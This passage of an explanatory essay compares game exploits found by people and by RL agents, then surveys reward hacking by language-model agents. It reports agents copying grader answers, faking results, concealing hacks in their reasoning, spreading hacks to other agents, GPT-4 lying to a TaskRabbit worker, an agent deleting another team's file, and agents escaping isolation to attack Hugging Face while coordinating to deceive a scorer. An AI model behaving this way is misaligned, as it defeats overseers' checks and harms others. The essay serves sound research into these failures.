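The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Before RL, the early-game model made crafting tables only 2.5 times as often as the broad model, which made about one every five hours. RL can turn a modest difference into a large one, but nobody reports having tested whether it did so here. The two accounts of the broad model's agent also differ. In the 2022 paper, it mined iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe, whereas Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe.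 The two accounts may describe different training runs.

### Hallucinating the goal in NetHack

In the NetHack case, the agent got its prior knowledge through the reward. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, gave the language model Llama 2 pairs of short messages from the game, asked which one suggested more progress, and trained a reward function on its answers. A separate RL agent, not Llama 2, played the game and earned a small reward for events that ranked high in Llama 2's answers, such as opening a door or killing a monster.

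One task was to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. The agent got a large reward for standing next to the Oracle and otherwise had only the language model's hints to guide it. Klissarov and colleagues reported that it succeeded in about 30 percent of episodes, while Dharna and colleagues later put the figure at 40 percent. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations.

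But the agent hardly ever left the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate it and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other characters. It then had to stand near a monster without attacking it and survive until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The test for success was based only on appearance, so the task was marked complete.

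An agent that received only the reward for reaching the Oracle never found this trick. It had almost nothing to learn from until its first success, so it could not become good enough at the game to survive until then. The language model's preferences rewarded fighting and exploring. They may also have helped more directly, because two of the messages that the reward function rated highly were offers to eat a corpse, and the trick required the agent to eat the mold's corpse.

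Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because the exploit appeared only when the language model's reward and the task reward were combined. The result also depended on details that seem unimportant. When the researchers reworded the language model's prompt but kept nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. When they changed the task so that success while hallucinating didn't count, agents with the original prompt also solved it without the exploit, though less often.

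Human-like preferences reduced another unwanted behaviour. NetHack players start with a pet, and an agent trained on the game's score killed it 99.4 percent of the time, partly because killing it earns points. An agent trained only on the language model's preferences killed it 33.4 percent of the time and still achieved a higher score. A prior can therefore steer an agent away from an easy exploit that most people would find distasteful and make it capable enough to reach a more elaborate one.

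The hallucination trick is easy to explain once somebody watches the agent, and a person could carry it out. It was unforeseen, but it is much less mysterious than the blinking platforms in Qbert. The same is true of phantom crafting. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that agents with human-like priors may find exploits that people missed but can still understand.

### How far training can move a searcher from its prior

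If an agent starts with human habits, best-of-n sampling, the simplest kind of optimization, can take it only a limited distance from them. In this method, a model produces n outputs and a scoring rule picks the best. An output can be picked only if it is among the n, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single sample. Picking the best of 100 therefore makes any output at most 100 times more likely.

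*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the exact multiplier for an output's probability as n × uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the model's outputs that score lower. An output that scores higher than all others has u = 1 and becomes n times as likely. With n = 16, a median output (u = 0.5) becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

RL can go further, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. If r(y) is the reward for an output y, π₀(y) is its probability under the original model and β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy is:

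π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a prior, π₀, on evidence from the reward. Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's outputs, makes the probabilities add up to 1 (*Learning When to Think*, 2026). The formula is the same whether the rewards come from human preferences or from automatic checks of correctness (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

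If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1 and exp(r/β) is at most e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the optimal policy can therefore make an output at most e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as it was under the original model. The limit is lower if the original model already does fairly well. If its average reward is 0.5, Z is at least e⁵, so the limit falls to e⁵, or about 150 times.

The table shows what this means for an exploit that earns a reward of 1 when everything else earns 0.

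| Chance under the original model | Chance with best of 100 | Chance under the optimal policy with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 96% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001% | 0.002% |

Under these conditions, an exploit that the original model would almost never produce stays rare, and the prior still largely determines what people see. But these limits depend on how the developers set up the search, and several common choices remove them.

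*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) also analyses a method that keeps sampling until an acceptable output appears. If one output in a million is acceptable, the method makes such outputs a million times more likely, but it needs about a million samples to do so.

**A weaker penalty or larger rewards.** With β = 0.01, the limit rises to e¹⁰⁰, which is too high to matter in practice. Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy maximizes reward among the actions the original model could ever take.

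If developers train a model to imitate its own best-of-100 outputs and then repeat the process with the new model, an output can become up to 10,000 times more likely after two rounds and up to a million times more likely after three. Similarly, if they replace the reference model π₀ with the newly trained model after a round of RL, two rounds at β = 0.1 can make an output up to 485 million times more likely.

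Without a penalty, there is no fixed limit on how far repeated policy-gradient updates can move the policy. In the made-up ramp example, a few more successes would have made the exploit almost certain.

The penalty on the Minecraft agents shrank from a weight of 0.2 to about 0.03 over some 4,000 rounds of training, so that the agent could eventually abandon human habits if doing so earned more reward. It also compared the two policies in the opposite order from the usual formula. Under this version, with a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy would choose even a one-in-a-billion action about 90 percent of the time if that action alone earned a reward of 1.

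Removing the penalty doesn't always make an agent behave more strangely. When Baker and colleagues trained the early-game model without it, the agent got stuck making the four simplest items. It had probably forgotten other human skills before it reached the stage where they would have been rewarded. The penalty had preserved those skills, and without it the agent would also have lost any exploit that depended on them.

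These formulas also describe the best possible policy. Real training may not reach it, because the agent has to find a rare exploit by chance before it can learn to use it.

A common behaviour can take over much more easily. Dharna and colleagues recount an accident at OpenAI, where a team trained a GPT language model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. The model could already write about weddings, and after this training it turned every story the researchers tried into a wedding party. Usually it found a reasonable way to get there, but at least once it ended the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

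People can depart from their habits much faster than this. A DoorDash driver who would never have thought of installing an outdated Android app might try it the same evening they read about it on a forum.

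## When people and algorithms search the same game

Forums also allow comparisons between people and algorithms. When an algorithm finds a trick in an old video game, longtime players argue about whether they had seen it before, and some try to do it themselves. The people and the algorithms had different equipment, amounts of time and reasons for playing, so these comparisons are not controlled experiments. But they can show whether an algorithm found something that people had missed, and sometimes why.

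### A rare find in Q*bert

The blinking-platform exploit in Q*bert was rare even with the method that found it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on the game three times, each time using 400 processors for ten hours. Every update tested 798 altered copies of the network on one game each. A run had time for up to thousands of updates, so it may have included a few million games. Only one run can have learned the exploit, since the other two ended with average scores of 16,673 and 5,137. The researchers also made three runs with OpenAI's evolution strategy, and the best of those averaged 12,775.

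The exploit worked in eight of the successful run's 30 test games, which was enough to raise the run's average to 263,242 points. The network always chose its highest-rated action, so the games differed only in a random delay of up to 30 steps at the start, during which the player did nothing.

The method had no special ability to work out how games work. With the same training budget, in most of its runs on Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent learned to dive to the bottom and fire left and right until the oxygen ran out. A human beginner would probably learn to surface for air after a few deaths.

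### What Q*bert players already knew

In 2018 the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* reported that nobody had discovered the loophole before. It quoted Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game. Davis thought the behaviour looked wrong and doubted that the arcade version would do the same, but did not know the code the researchers had used. They had trained their AI on the version for the Atari 2600, a home console, which is a separate program, so we can learn little from Davis's surprise about what players of the Atari version knew.

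Those players soon compared notes on AtariAge, a forum for Atari enthusiasts. In a thread started by LS650 (2018), one player suspected that the bug was in the emulator, the program the researchers had used to imitate the console. Another player remembered seeing the blinking mode once on a real console but didn't know what had triggered it.

A player called FujiSkunk gave a fuller account in a second thread, which mckafka99 (2018) started. FujiSkunk used to tug on the joystick while the game was counting up the bonus at the end of a level, hoping to move as soon as the next level began. Sometimes the character jumped off the bottom of the pyramid instead, and the next level started in the wrong colour. This happened often enough to show that the game had a bug, but FujiSkunk could never produce it reliably, always died soon afterwards and never noticed any extra points.

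FujiSkunk wrote this after the news had come out, so hindsight may have shaped the memory. Another player in the thread had played the game a lot but had never seen the bug. On this evidence, some people had probably seen the bug before 2018, but nobody is known to have used it to score.

The difference may lie in what each search was for. FujiSkunk wanted a head start on the next level and saw only a glitch that made the player lose a life. The evolution strategy selected networks by score alone, so a network that stumbled on the bug and survived for a while would have stood out at once. People had probably not found the exploit, even though FujiSkunk had found the bug.

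### Reproducing and explaining the bug

Players tried several ideas before they could repeat the trick. One guessed that it required pushing the joystick in opposite directions at once, and another that it worked only on the last life. On 28 March 2018, four weeks after the first reports, a player called gsampson35 announced a solution, and later described using it on a real console. The solution was to follow the algorithm's route through the first level, pause for a split second when the level ended, and then move.

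Atari Compendium's *Q*BERT*, a catalogue of the game's quirks, explains why the pause matters. When players copied the algorithm's moves exactly, on a console or in an emulator, a red enemy appeared and the next round began as usual. When they paused slightly before the first jump, the blinking continued. The players also found that they could climb higher up the pyramid by jumping when the square underfoot was blue, and return to the normal game by jumping on the remaining disc at the lower left.

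Kotaku mentioned only that players had duplicated the glitch in tool-assisted speedruns, in which a player programs the inputs into an emulator. But gsampson35 did it without such tools, so a person can perform the exploit by hand. This fits how the algorithm played, choosing a new action only every fourth frame, or 15 times a second.

The console version also rules out a fault that exists only in the researchers' emulator. It was reasonable to suspect one, because emulator faults have misled people too. *Lobsterzelda's A2600 Seaquest in 17:01.97* describes a glitch in an earlier tool-assisted run of Seaquest. An error in the emulator let the player's ship get a few pixels further into an enemy submarine before dying than it could on a real Atari. Nobody noticed the difference until years after the run was published.

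The cause of the Q*bert bug may now be known too. In July 2020, forum member ChildOfCv proposed an explanation in the thread that LS650 had started. The game stores the countdown that ends a level right after a list of horizontal positions, one for each row where objects can fall. A different bug sometimes makes an enemy called Coily move two squares at once. If this happens when Coily is just above the bottom row, it lands below the pyramid. The game then keeps writing Coily's position over the countdown, so the countdown never reaches zero and the level never ends.

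This would also explain why Coily disappears from the screen but still makes a noise. ChildOfCv had not checked the game's memory while the bug was happening, so the idea remains a hypothesis, but it is specific enough that somebody with a suitable emulator could test it.

The other Q*bert exploit, in which the character lures Coily off the edge, was not new. The Atari Compendium credits player Tom E. Swingle with a nearly identical trick. His version starts from the top of the pyramid and goes off to the right, while the algorithm's starts one row down and goes off to the left. Chrabaszcz and colleagues thought the character lost a life and earned another with the points for the kill, but according to the Compendium, the game does not take a life. If the players are right, the researchers misunderstood even this exploit, which seemed easy to explain.

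### Two bugs in Montezuma's Revenge

Players of Montezuma's Revenge clearly found one of its bugs, the "treasure room curse", before algorithms used it. Ecoffet and colleagues report that in 51 of the 57 runs where Go-Explore finished the first level, the highest-scoring route used this bug. The last room of each level contains gems worth 1,000 points, and the game normally moves the player on after a short time. With the right moves, the player can stay indefinitely while new gems keep appearing.

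Atari Compendium's *MONTEZUMA'S REVENGE* credits a treasure-room trick to a player named Enrique Rodriguez. It involves pushing against the right-hand side of the room, where the player came in, until the music stops. The player then doesn't fall through the floor and can collect enough treasure to push the score counter past its limit of a million, but can never leave. A player in one of the Q*bert threads mentioned the glitch on 1 March 2018, eight months before Go-Explore was announced.

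This bug was probably easy for both people and Go-Explore to find. A person might push against a wall by accident or to see what happens. Go-Explore's random exploration repeated the previous action 95 percent of the time, so it also tended to keep pushing in one direction. Once it had stayed in the room, the gems raised its score, so the algorithm kept the route.

Ecoffet and colleagues did not want their results to depend on the curse, so they discarded every route that had not reached the highest level in its run. This works because a player under the curse cannot reach the next level. The version of Go-Explore that had knowledge of the game's layout did not need this filter, as none of its best routes used the bug. That version averaged 666,474 points, and its best run finished 1,441 levels, so moving on may have earned more points than staying.

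In 2026 Mhammedi and Cohan reported a "previously undocumented bug" that they found in another room while exploring the game with GowU. The room is in the middle of each level and contains a torch and a rolling skull. If a player carrying a key climbs onto the rope on the right, jumps left and touches the skull's platform, the key disappears and the score goes up. The game presumably responds as if the player had opened a door, which is the normal way to use up a key.

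The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can fetch it and repeat the trick forever. This loop would have trapped GowU on one level, so Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector that runs whenever the score rises. It compares a small patch of the screen with stored images of the room, then checks the last four frames for the sudden movement of a jump from the rope. If both checks are positive, GowU treats that copy of the game as dead, as it would after a lost life.

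Even if the bug was undocumented, players may already have found it. Mhammedi and Cohan do not describe asking players or searching player forums. The Compendium's page on Montezuma's Revenge does not mention the bug, but it lists only three curiosities, compared with a dozen for Q*bert. FujiSkunk's experience shows that a player can run into a bug repeatedly without writing it down. A player who touched the platform with a key might have been annoyed rather than pleased, because the key would no longer be available to open a door.

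Nobody has reported trying the trick by hand. It does not look difficult, and GowU found it in a version of the game that randomly repeated actions, which suggests it does not need perfect timing. The trick is easy to describe, although its cause in the game's code is unknown.

People disagree about whether the reappearing key is itself a fault. *atari reset*, a code page for an earlier agent that learned from a single human demonstration, calls it a flaw in the emulator. Mhammedi and Cohan call it a feature of the game, because some levels require the first room's key more than once. Some of their best agents move back and forth between that room and the next one, waiting for the key to reappear instead of fetching other keys from far away.

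### Testing the goalie in NHL 26

Before releasing a game, Electronic Arts has people look for exploits, such as ways to score too easily against the computer-controlled goalie in the ice hockey game NHL 26. Fuchs and colleagues, who work for the company, used RL agents for the same task in a development version of the game, with one attacker against the goalie.

Fuchs and colleagues tried to rule out superhuman movement and reactions. They limited each agent to the buttons and sticks of an ordinary controller, let it choose an action only on every fifth frame, and smoothed its stick movements. The agents still had some advantages over people, since they received exact positions and speeds instead of a picture, apparently without any added delay.

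The ordinary training runs took between 16 minutes and two and a half hours each and produced only two strategies. Nine of the 20 agents learned a snapshot from the left of the goal, and the other 11 learned a backhand from the right. A tester who considered these shots exploits would have to fix both weaknesses before further runs were likely to reveal a third.

The researchers' new method, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), changes the reward instead. After an agent finishes training, the software records its average shooting position and its most common type of shot. The next agent earns nothing for a goal scored with that type of shot from within two metres of that position, so it has to find another way to score. The game's developers helped choose this rule, so people decided in advance what counted as a different strategy.

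One search trained 30 agents in 48 hours on a single PC. The first ten all learned to score on more than 10 percent of their attempts, but only nine of the other 20 did. A second search trained ten agents in 14 hours and found a partly different set of strategies.

When the researchers first showed their results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The agents could still find these exploits because the researchers had used an outdated version of the game. The agents also found ways to score without shooting, which surprised the researchers, whose software had recorded strategies only when an agent took a shot.

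The overlap is hard to measure from what Fuchs and colleagues report. They do not give the total number of exploits the testers knew, so the agents may have missed some. They also do not say whether any of the other strategies were exploits the testers had missed, and they keep the six matches secret so that players cannot use them. A contest between one attacker and one goalie leaves less room for surprises than a whole game.

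Even so, the result suggests that much of the strangeness of machine exploits comes from the machine's equipment. These agents began with no knowledge of hockey, but when they had to use a controller at something like human speed, they found several of the same weaknesses that people did.

### Ignorance as an advantage

An earlier paper from the company, *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021), argued that not knowing how the designers want people to play can help an agent find exploits. The researchers demonstrated this in a small test level where one wall lacked the part that makes it solid. A scripted agent followed a built-in map of walkable routes and never went through that wall. An RL agent, rewarded for getting closer to its goal, soon learned to walk through it. In another test, the researchers planted five places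 where a player would get stuck, and the positions where the RL agents ran out of time revealed all five.

These tests only modestly support the argument. The scripted agent was bound to miss the gap, because it followed a map that routed it around the wall. No human testers searched the level, though a professional might well have pushed against the wall on purpose.

Bergdahl and colleagues also say that RL agents are more likely than scripted agents to find bugs because they behave more like human players. This seems to conflict with their other reason for using RL, but the two are compatible if an agent can move as freely as a person without sharing the person's assumptions about where it is worth going.

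The paper estimates that the researchers' five computers could perform as many actions as 3,000 human players, assuming each person takes ten actions a second and the agents together take 30,000. This estimate counts button presses and doesn't measure how widely the agents or the people would search the game.

### Donkey Kong after 44 years

People can also borrow a machine's advantages. In the 1981 arcade game Donkey Kong, a bug stops even the best players at round 117, which they call the kill screen. According to heise online's *Donkey Kong killscreen overcome after 44 years*, the game calculates the time for each round from a number stored in eight bits, which can hold values only up to 255. At round 117 the number should be 260, but it wraps round to 4. The player then has about eight seconds, far too little time to reach the top of the screen, and the character dies.

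GamesRadar's *After 44 years, Donkey Kong player discovers that the legendary kill screen* (2025) describes how a speedrunner known as Kosmic got past the kill screen. He used a glitch that lets the character climb a broken ladder and keep climbing where there is no ladder. The player holds the joystick down for four frames and taps it up on the fifth. Players had suggested this glitch for the kill screen as early as 2013, but even with programmed inputs the time ran out. Kosmic did not know about that result when he tested the idea in an emulator, and it worked.

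He had been lucky. The timer goes down each time Donkey Kong rolls a barrel, and the gaps between barrels vary. The player needs a good initial delay, which happens about a third of the time, followed by an extra-long one, which happens 1 time in 32. About one try in a hundred has both. Kosmic and other players worked this out after he succeeded, by studying the game's code and behaviour.

A person could not realistically do this on an arcade machine. The player would have to perform the ladder trick 90 times in a row, 12 times a second, which means moving the joystick 24 times a second. Just reaching round 117 takes more than an hour and a half. Kosmic can reach it without tools, but he said of the rest, "This will not happen for real." In the emulator he continued to round 122, where time ran out again and the ladder trick could not help.

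People therefore cannot perform the exploit, although they thought of it and can explain every part of it. Many RL agents could not perform it either. An agent that chooses an action only every fourth frame, as in the Atari experiments, cannot repeat a five-frame pattern 12 times a second.

Besides timing inputs precisely, people using an emulator can save a position, try an input, and go back if it fails, much as Go-Explore does. They can also change the game to answer a question about it. In Montezuma's Revenge, one room has an exit that no player can reach. The Atari Compendium recounts that Luc Pycke used an emulator to place the character beside the exit and found an invisible wall blocking it.

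### The searcher and its tools

The table compares the conditions under which people or algorithms found these exploits. For exploits that people found by hand, the two middle columns describe the algorithm that also found them.

| Exploit | First known user | Saved positions? | Finest timing | Can people do it by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert's blinking platforms | Algorithm | No | Every fourth frame | Yes |
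| Montezuma's treasure room | Person | Yes | Every fourth frame | Yes |
| Montezuma's middle room | Algorithm | Yes | Every fourth frame | Probably, but untested |
| Six NHL 26 strategies | Human testers | No | Every fifth frame | Yes |
| Donkey Kong's kill screen | Person with an emulator | Available | Every frame | No |

How precisely a player can act depends on the player's tools. The only exploit here that people cannot perform by hand came from a person who could set the input for every frame. The algorithms acted less often, and people could copy what the algorithms found in Q*bert. So if a worker uses a bot, an employer can infer little from the limits of human timing about which exploits are possible. Tools also make trials and resets easy, for a person using an emulator as well as for an algorithm in a simulator.

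A searcher's goal can also vary. FujiSkunk was thinking about the next level and overlooked the points. Someone whose pay depended on the score would have had more reason to look at it, and many workers measured by software are in that position.

Prior knowledge is more a property of the searcher, but among people it varies with their jobs and experience. Testers look for behaviour that ordinary players would avoid. People can also benefit from ignorance, as Kosmic did by trying an idea that better-informed players had reason to think was hopeless.

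The clearest difference between people and algorithms in these cases is that people could reason about why an exploit might work. Q*bert players saw one video, adapted its moves by adding a short pause, and later suggested that the cause lay in the game's memory. Donkey Kong players held on to an idea for 12 years although it had never worked, whereas a standard RL agent has no way to favour a plan that has never raised its reward.

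People's understanding also carries over when a game changes. Fuchs and colleagues point out that a trained NHL agent may fail after an update just because the goalie moves slightly differently, and that a new search may miss the old exploit by chance. To check whether a fix worked, a human tester has to copy the agent's strategy and try it on the updated goalie.

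## Exploits found by language-model agents

After seeing one video of the algorithm's trick, Q*bert players could ask why it worked and adapt it. Language-model agents can do some of the same reasoning. A language model first learns to predict text that people have written, including a lot of code. Developers then train it further with RL, often on tasks whose results a program can check, such as passing software tests. They turn it into an agent by letting it run commands and read and edit files. The agent has a rich human prior, as a worker does, and has also been through many rounds of trial and error, like the hide-and-seek agents. Its exploits could therefore resemble those of either.

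### Shortcuts in office work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests 13 models on work that a data analyst or programmer might do. The agents build a data pipeline, trace a fault through log files, speed up a slow program or reconstruct missing records. Each kind of task has six steps. The agent has 15 minutes, and its instructions mention neither cheating nor monitoring. A grader that the agent cannot reach recomputes the answers, and a set of fixed rules searches the record of the agent's commands for six kinds of exploit:

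- **Leakage:** taking the answer from information left lying near the task.
- **Tampering:** changing the code or settings that measure the result.
- **Sequence manipulation:** skipping required steps and making up their output.
- **Proxy gaming:** satisfying a shallow check, such as one for the right format, without doing the work.
- **Special-casing:** preparing answers only for the examples that the agent can see.
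- **Denial of evaluation:** crashing or stalling the grader.

In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to pick out certain entries from a large log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. It looked through the task folder, found an index meant for the grader and copied the answers, using two commands. In another run, DeepSeek's R1-Zero had to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checks submissions and found that the script never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty file with plausible, made-up figures.

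Each agent had one attempt and received no score along the way, so it could not have found these exploits by trial and error during the task. R1-Zero read the rule and reasoned about what it would miss, much as drivers reasoned from supply and demand to the log-off. Earlier training may have taught it to look for such gaps.

Models explicitly justified 72 percent of the exploits for which their written reasoning was visible, usually by calling the shortcut efficient or practical. The agents also cheated more when honest work became harder. The benchmark has a second version of each task with more data, tighter limits and extra complications, but the same opportunities to cheat. Honest solutions took a median of 23 commands on the harder tasks, compared with 12 on the standard ones, and none of the 13 models cheated less. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet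 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8 percent. This resembles the Minecraft case, where the agent that could already make real tools did not fall for phantom crafting.

Most of these shortcuts were easy to block. When the benchmark restricted file access and checked each step more strictly, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

### What RL adds to a human prior

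DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by RL. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, V3 used an exploit 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 percent. The gap was at least 11 percentage points in each of the four kinds of task.

This is strong evidence that something in R1-Zero's later training encouraged exploits, but the two models differ in all of that training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL. RL also does not always lead to a high rate of exploits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained with RL too, alongside training for safety and helpfulness, and neither used an exploit on the standard tasks.

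In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) carried out the RL themselves, training four small open models on 1,461 hard programming problems and rewarding them mainly for passing tests. Three known tricks could fool the testing software: ending the tests early, faking a match with the right answer, and altering the report of the results. The models learned about the tricks either from their instructions or from documents the researchers had added to their earlier training.

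All four models began using the tricks during RL, however they had learned of them. When the instructions forbade cheating, the models started later and cheated less, but they did not stop. With the same reward and the same added documents, two models mostly ended the tests early, while a third mostly altered the report.

People had already written about these tricks, and RL made them common. This is also what we would expect from a search that starts from human text, given the limits on best-of-n sampling and KL-penalized training. The hide-and-seek agents had no description of box surfing to start from, so they first had to find it by chance, whereas a language model can start with an exploit it has read about.

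A model's own account of its cheating can be misleading. In the runs with added documents, about 30 percent of the reasoning that accompanied the two Qwen models' hacks left out the trick or made it look legitimate. For the other two models, from Google and Meta, the figure was nearly 100 percent. When Hu and colleagues asked one model about the tricks directly, it recognized them as cheating but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating. A programmer could still explain the exploit from the submitted code, without relying on the model's account.

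### How often current agents cheat

The models tested in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* are no longer the newest. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that tests current models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's reward-hacking test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

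| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Twenty-five scenarios run five times each make 125 runs, so a rate of 0.8 percent would be a single case. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences near the top mean little. The differences between the top and the bottom are much too large to be due to chance.

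Gray Swan counts as exploits tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, as a hurried employee might.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found more aggressive behaviour in tests on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. According to CyberScoop, the cheating included searching the internet for solutions, probing the evaluation software for the answers, and attacking unrelated systems. A person with the right skills would recognize all of these as ways to cheat on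 a hacking test.

The institute also found no link between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated. Its researchers attributed the differences in cheating to training and alignment techniques. A cheating rate is therefore a poor measure of an agent's ability to find exploits, because a capable agent may notice a shortcut and not use it.

A low rate on one test may also miss other kinds of gaming. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one writer's opinion, but it does not contradict Gray Swan's figure, because an agent can leave other people's files alone and still write its answers to please a grader.

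### How widely the agents search

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* helps separate the ability to find exploits from the inclination to use them. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 types not included in the examples. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35 percent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS cheated in about a quarter of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. A test that counted only unprompted cheating would therefore have made Qwen look far less able than GPT-OSS at finding exploits.

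The same result suggests that the search was fairly narrow. Even when looking for exploits, the models missed nearly two-thirds of the ones the researchers already knew about. More attempts might help a lot or hardly at all. If each exploit had an independent 35 percent chance of being found on each try, ten tries would find almost 99 percent of them. If a model found the same third every time, ten tries would find no more than one did. Most real cases probably fall between the two. These were small models, so stronger ones may also do better.

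Training a model to use one exploit can encourage others. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*) trained a model to game programming tests and found that its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they wanted to hear, rose by 22.5 percent, although nothing had rewarded it for flattery. A language model can carry a general habit of pleasing the scorer from one task to another, whereas an RL agent that learns to surf on a box in a simulator gains no advantage in Q*bert.

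### How exploits pass between agents

An exploit that one agent finds can spread to others through shared code, much as drivers' tactics spread through forums. Hu and colleagues tested this with two of the models that had learned to cheat. For each model, they showed other agents several of its passing programs, taken from different problems, and then had those agents write their own. The table shows how often the agents' submissions contained a confirmed hack after five examples.

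| Agent that saw the examples | Source that altered test reports | Source that ended tests early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The source models were much smaller than the leading models that copied them. Hu and colleagues think the first trick spread better because it comes in a file that looks like an ordinary part of the test setup, while a command that ends the tests looks out of place in a solution. A worker's trick also spreads more easily if it looks like normal practice.

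Among the agents that did not copy, GPT-5.5 was probably unwilling rather than unable, since it is a strong programmer, but some weaker models may not have understood the trick or been able to reproduce it. Hardly any cheating spread when the researchers used sources that had received only the documents or only the RL. Other agents apparently copied a source only if it both knew a trick and had been rewarded for using it.

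The researchers then removed the source and let agents learn from each other's programs in a chain. Across all the problems, honest solutions usually reduced the share of hacks. But on problems that an agent could solve honestly at most half the time, cheating often persisted, and in one set of chains it grew.

A simplified calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose that each agent sees k earlier programs, a small share x of which are hacks. Its chance of seeing a hack is about kx. Suppose also that it copies a hack it has seen with probability θ, and that without one it writes an honest program that passes with probability u. The share of hacks among the next round's passing programs is then about:

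x × kθ / u

The share of hacks grows if kθ/u is more than 1 and shrinks if it is less. With five examples and a 10 percent chance of copying, the factor is about 0.63 for an agent that solves 80 percent of the problems honestly, so the cheating dies out. If the agent solves only 40 percent honestly, the factor is 1.25, and the share of hacks rises by a quarter each round until hacks are no longer rare.

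In the chains where cheating grew, agents also justified their hacks more often and more persuasively. Drivers on forums similarly repeat each other's reasons for a tactic. Cheating can also spread to agents with other jobs, since models trained to write cheating code also wrote plans that honest programming agents then carried out. Having an agent review the code reduced hacks, though a separate reviewer sometimes rejected honest solutions.

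In July 2026 a much larger group of agents shared ideas without permission. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

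The agents' exchange of messages is the closest known parallel to a drivers' forum. It reduces the work of searching, because one agent's finding can spare the others from repeating the search. But it does not necessarily broaden the search. If most of the agents pursue the same promising idea, their 70,000 messages may cover only slightly more possibilities than a few hundred would.

### Fooling people and learned judges

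Some tactics of drivers and freelancers depended on knowing how a customer would react. A program that acted at random was unlikely to exploit this, but a language model can. Dharna and colleagues recount a safety test in which GPT-4 got a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle meant to keep programs off a website. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The researchers had suggested hiring somebody and passed on the messages, but GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. Drivers told similar sob stories to get passengers to cancel.

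Developers also use neural networks as judges. In RL from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The first model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's weaknesses come from patterns it happened to learn from the rankings, so nobody can find them by reading a written rule and looking for gaps.

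Many of these weaknesses are still familiar. Beigi and colleagues measured three kinds of exploit before and after RL. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Behaviour | Before RL | After RL | After RL with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in when a user disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% |
| Average length of an answer, in tokens (short pieces of text) | 142 | 341 | 261 |
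| Games programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% |

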